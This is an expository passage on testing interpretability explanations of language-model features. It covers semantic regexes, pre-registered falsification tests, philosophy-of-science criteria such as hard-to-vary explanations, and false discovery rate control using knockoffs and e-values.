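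The next table compares semantic regexes with free-text explanations written from each feature's 20 strongest passages. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored both kinds for 100 features per layer. Each cell gives the free-text score first.

| Metric | GPT-2 small, 25,000 features | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.45, 0.47 |
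| Detection | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52, 0.37 | 0.49, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text holds for clarity, but the regexes score lower in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and the gap in purity is large. The regexes may score lower partly because some patterns are too narrow. The scorer also had a short description of the notation to work from and sometimes misinterpreted it. Free text may also score higher because it is vague, since a scorer can interpret a loose phrase generously.

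The regexes were more consistent than the free-text descriptions. When the explainer was given different samples of passages for the same feature, it produced identical regexes 33.6% of the time. Two free-text methods produced identical descriptions 12.2% and 0% of the time. However, shorter descriptions are more likely to match by chance, and the regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the free-text method in the table.

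A study with 24 AI practitioners tested whether readers could tell what an explanation rules out. For each description, either a regex or free text, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Regexes did as well as free text or better for nine of the 12 features. One participant took the free-text description "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening, while everyone who used the regex included "p.m."

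The researchers chose features whose regex and free-text descriptions were both accurate, so the study doesn't show how readers would do with typical explanations. A regex can also be too short. `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text description led them to write longer phrases.

Semantic regexes still leave some ambiguity. The notation doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes "Fruit", and field names are still ordinary English. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on names such as "Taylor Swift", but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on "guitarist".

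### A test fixed in advance

Researchers can also keep the English sentence and decide, before looking at any results, what would refute it. One example is another explanation quoted by Huang and colleagues, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The explanation has at least three readings. The neuron might fire only on years from those decades, on all years but more reliably on those, or on all years equally, in which case "mostly" describes only the passages the explainer read. "The 2000s" could also mean either a decade or a century.

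Suppose the tester chooses the second reading and rewrites the explanation as "four-digit years, more reliably those from 1980–1989 and 2000–2009". The plan could then be:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Activation threshold | The neuron is active if its value on any token of the number exceeds 10% of its highest recorded activation |
| Scope | Four-digit numbers in English web pages that the explainer did not see, excluding forms such as "'85" and "the eighties" |
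| Positives | 100 passages, five for each of the 20 years named |
| Other decades | 100 passages, five for each year from 1970–1979 and 1990–1999 |
| Close negatives | 100 passages that use the same 20 numbers in other ways, such as "room 2004" |
| Rival explanation | "Four-digit years", which predicts no difference between decades |
| Pass mark | Active in at least 70 positives, in at least 30 fewer passages from other decades, and in at most 10 close negatives |
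| Refuting result | A failure on any of these three conditions |

The pattern of results also suggests what is wrong with a refuted explanation:

| Positives | Other decades | Close negatives | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 41 | 4 | The explanation passes |
| 88 | 83 | 5 | Refuted, and the rival fits better |
| 90 | 45 | 52 | Refuted, because the neuron often fires when the number isn't a year |
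| 48 | 6 | 1 | Refuted, because the neuron misses more than half of the positives |

If the neuron's true firing rates are 85%, 40% and 5%, the explanation has about a 98% chance of passing. If the rival is right and the neuron fires on 85% of years from any decade, that chance is practically zero. With only 20 passages per group and the same proportions, these chances would be 82% and 0.7%. The larger test may be less reliable than it looks, because each group has only 20 years and the neuron could respond the same way to every mention of a particular year.

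Fixing the reading in advance matters because a tester who tries all three readings has three chances of success. An agent that keeps revising an explanation until it passes has a similar advantage.

The controls also have to match the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical pattern should still respond when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not.

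The plan also defines what counts as an observation. Popper held that every test has to stop at some statement that researchers agree to accept, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Such a statement might be that a passage contains the year 1985 and that the neuron reached 14% of its maximum activation on it. Two people could easily check this and agree, but they would find it harder to agree on whether a passage mentions a food item related to pizza.

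### When one counterexample is not enough

An explanation can accurately say that a feature "mostly" responds to something, because some features respond more reliably to some inputs than to others. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but one inactive passage about 1985 doesn't refute the claim that a neuron is active on at least 90% of passages about years from the 1980s.

Testing a claim about a rate requires a random sample and a decision rule. If the true rate is 90%, the neuron will miss at least four of 20 passages 13% of the time, and at least five 4% of the time. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true explanation should therefore reject it only if the neuron misses five or more.

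How the tester finds counterexamples also affects which claims they can refute. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features. Such a search can refute the claim that a feature fires only on reasoning, but not the claim that it fires mostly on reasoning.

### What a failed test refutes

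A prediction depends on the explanation and on assumptions about the scorer, the test passages and the feature. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Popper allowed scientists to save a theory by changing another assumption, as long as the change led to new predictions that could fail. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune. Excuses for a failed explanation should meet the same standard:

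| Possible excuse | A new prediction that could fail |
|---|---|
| The scorer misread the explanation | People who read it predict the activations correctly |
| The passages have the wrong labels | Annotators who can't see the activations correct the labels, and the errors disappear |
| A more specific feature fired instead | The tester can name that feature, and it fires on the missed passages |
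| The passages were too short | The feature fires on the same sentences in longer passages |

"The neuron ignores unimportant years" is not a legitimate rescue unless someone can identify the unimportant years without looking at the activations.

A failed test is stronger evidence against an explanation when correct explanations rarely fail it. Suppose an explanation has a 60% chance of being correct, and wrong explanations fail the test 90% of the time. If correct explanations fail 20% of the time because of bad scorers or labels, a failure lowers the chance to 25%. If better scorers and labels reduce that 20% to 5%, a failure lowers it to 8%. Researchers can estimate how often correct explanations fail by testing features with well-established explanations, such as the one for Arabic script.

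Critics of Popper such as Imre Lakatos argued that scientists keep a theory with known failures until they have a better one. This policy is sensible for feature explanations too. If the explanation "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" fails but every rival predicts worse, researchers can keep it as the best available description and report its error rates.

### Explanations that become lists

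An explainer can keep an explanation from being refuted by adding an exception after every failure. The explanation may end up as a list of words, which is still falsifiable because each entry makes a definite prediction. Falsifiability is therefore not enough to make an explanation good.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to identify "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They treat falsifiability as a minimum requirement. When comparing falsifiable explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data ("fruitfulness") and being "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch.

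One example is the Greek myth in which the world turns cold whenever Demeter's daughter visits the underworld. The myth is falsifiable because it predicts winter everywhere at once, which Australia's seasons refute. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and make the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because changing its details would change what it predicts.

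They define an explanation E as hard to vary if small edits can't raise this value:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose an explanation gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.9. Correcting one wrong prediction then gains log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits, while naming one word out of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Adding "except 'magenta'" to "color words" is therefore worthwhile only if it corrects the predictions for at least five passages. Restricting "days of the week" to those "after 'on'" adds two words, so it must correct at least ten, which is easy if the neuron does not activate on weekdays elsewhere.

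The calculation depends on how one measures complexity. For example, the explanation "color words" is short only because English already has a name for that category. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently, and regard which one to use for interpretability as an open question.

They also give a measure of how ad hoc an added hypothesis H is:

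ad hocness = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

B is the background knowledge. Suppose H is "the neuron does not fire on 'magenta'". If 99% of neurons do not fire on that word, but the explanation "color words" gives H only a 10% probability, the ad hocness is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The exception may be true, but the explanation gives no reason to expect it.

Vague explanations have low precision, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as the average log probability that an explanation would give to the data if the explanation were true. This differs from the more familiar meaning of precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. An explanation that gives every passage a 50% chance of activating the feature has a precision of −1 bit per passage. One that gives every passage either a 90% or a 10% chance has a precision of −0.47 bits.

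Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider SAE explanations falsifiable but only moderately hard to vary. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so their activations are almost free parameters, and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active. This criticism mainly concerns the SAE's account of the model's internal state. An individual feature could still have a simple and accurate description.

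A list is sometimes the right explanation for a feature. One semantic regex describes a feature that fires on clothing or "Ernest", which no single concept would cover. Ma and colleagues use separate components for such cases. The "clothing" component still lets a reader predict that the feature will fire on garments the explainer never saw. Another regex lists "by", "(", "last", "then" and several other tokens, which gives the reader no basis for predicting what else might activate the feature.

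### Controlling errors across thousands of features

Even a good test makes many mistakes when researchers use it thousands of times. Suppose they test 10,000 explanations and 1,000 are right. If the test passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, then 900 right explanations and 450 wrong ones pass, so a third of the accepted explanations are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted results that are false. Two recent methods control this rate for claims about features.

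Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looks for features related to whether a film review is positive or negative. For each feature, the method creates a random "knockoff" that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no additional information about the reviews. A classifier then receives the features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets the statistic:

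W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds no information about the reviews, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every feature with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest cutoff that satisfies:

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

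Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 features from Pythia-70M, with a target rate q of 10%. The method selected 129 features, so at most 11 others could have had an equally strong negative value, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093.

Failing to select a feature doesn't show that it is irrelevant, though Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so the error rate in this particular list could be higher. It also depends on realistic knockoffs, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are often exactly zero.

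*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) tests whether a model needs a feature for a task. The method compares the model's behavior with and without the feature and summarizes the evidence as an e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings.

In a simplified version, the gambler starts with 1. For each prompt, the gambler bets that removing the feature will do more harm than removing a control feature. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the two features matter equally, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected total stays at 1. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of bets, researchers can stop at any time without raising the error rate. Such tests are therefore called "anytime-valid".

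With K features and a target rate α, the e-BH procedure accepts the k features with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them reach:

K / (α × k)

Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. At a target rate of 5%, the procedure accepted six features. Each must have had an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6) ≈ 297, which would require 15 straight wins in the simplified version.

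The knockoff method selected no features in the same data. This may be weak evidence about the features, because the numerator in the knockoff rule is always at least 1. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, the rule must select either no features or at least 20, so it can't find a group of six.

These tests evaluate claims about features, and neither calculation uses the features' explanations. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the knockoff method doesn't show what a feature represents or whether it has a causal role. Five of Khera's six features have published explanations that fit the task, which is encouraging, but the 5% error rate doesn't apply to those explanations. Guo and colleagues add that neither approach tests the predicted effect of a specified intervention.

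Researchers could use the same decision rules for explanations. They would try to reject the hypothesis that an explanation predicts no better than its closest rival by betting on passages where the two make different predictions. For the neuron that responds to years, those would be passages from the other decades.

### The case for loose labels

Not every label has to meet these standards. Popper thought that untestable ideas could be useful and could become testable later. His example was Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the sun, which at first made no predictions that could refute it. Huang and colleagues likewise accept that GPT-4's explanations can help researchers explore hypotheses, although they found high error rates.

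The label "pizza and related food items" is useful to someone searching a dictionary of millions of features. If it is slightly wrong, that person loses a few minutes reading passages. A stricter label might make the feature harder to find, since a search for "food" would miss a label that named only "mozzarella" and "pepperoni". An explainer given 20 passages may also have no basis for drawing an exact boundary, and forcing it to draw one could replace "related to" with an invented detail.

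Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of its role is wrong. A label such as "court cases" needs more support when it serves as evidence about the model than when it only helps with a search. They rate the evidence for a description as weak if it comes only from selected activating passages, and as moderate if the description predicts activations on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger evidence requires close negatives and counterexamples, and the description must distinguish the feature from similar ones. Publishing this rating beside each label would let people search with weakly supported labels without mistaking them for tested explanations.
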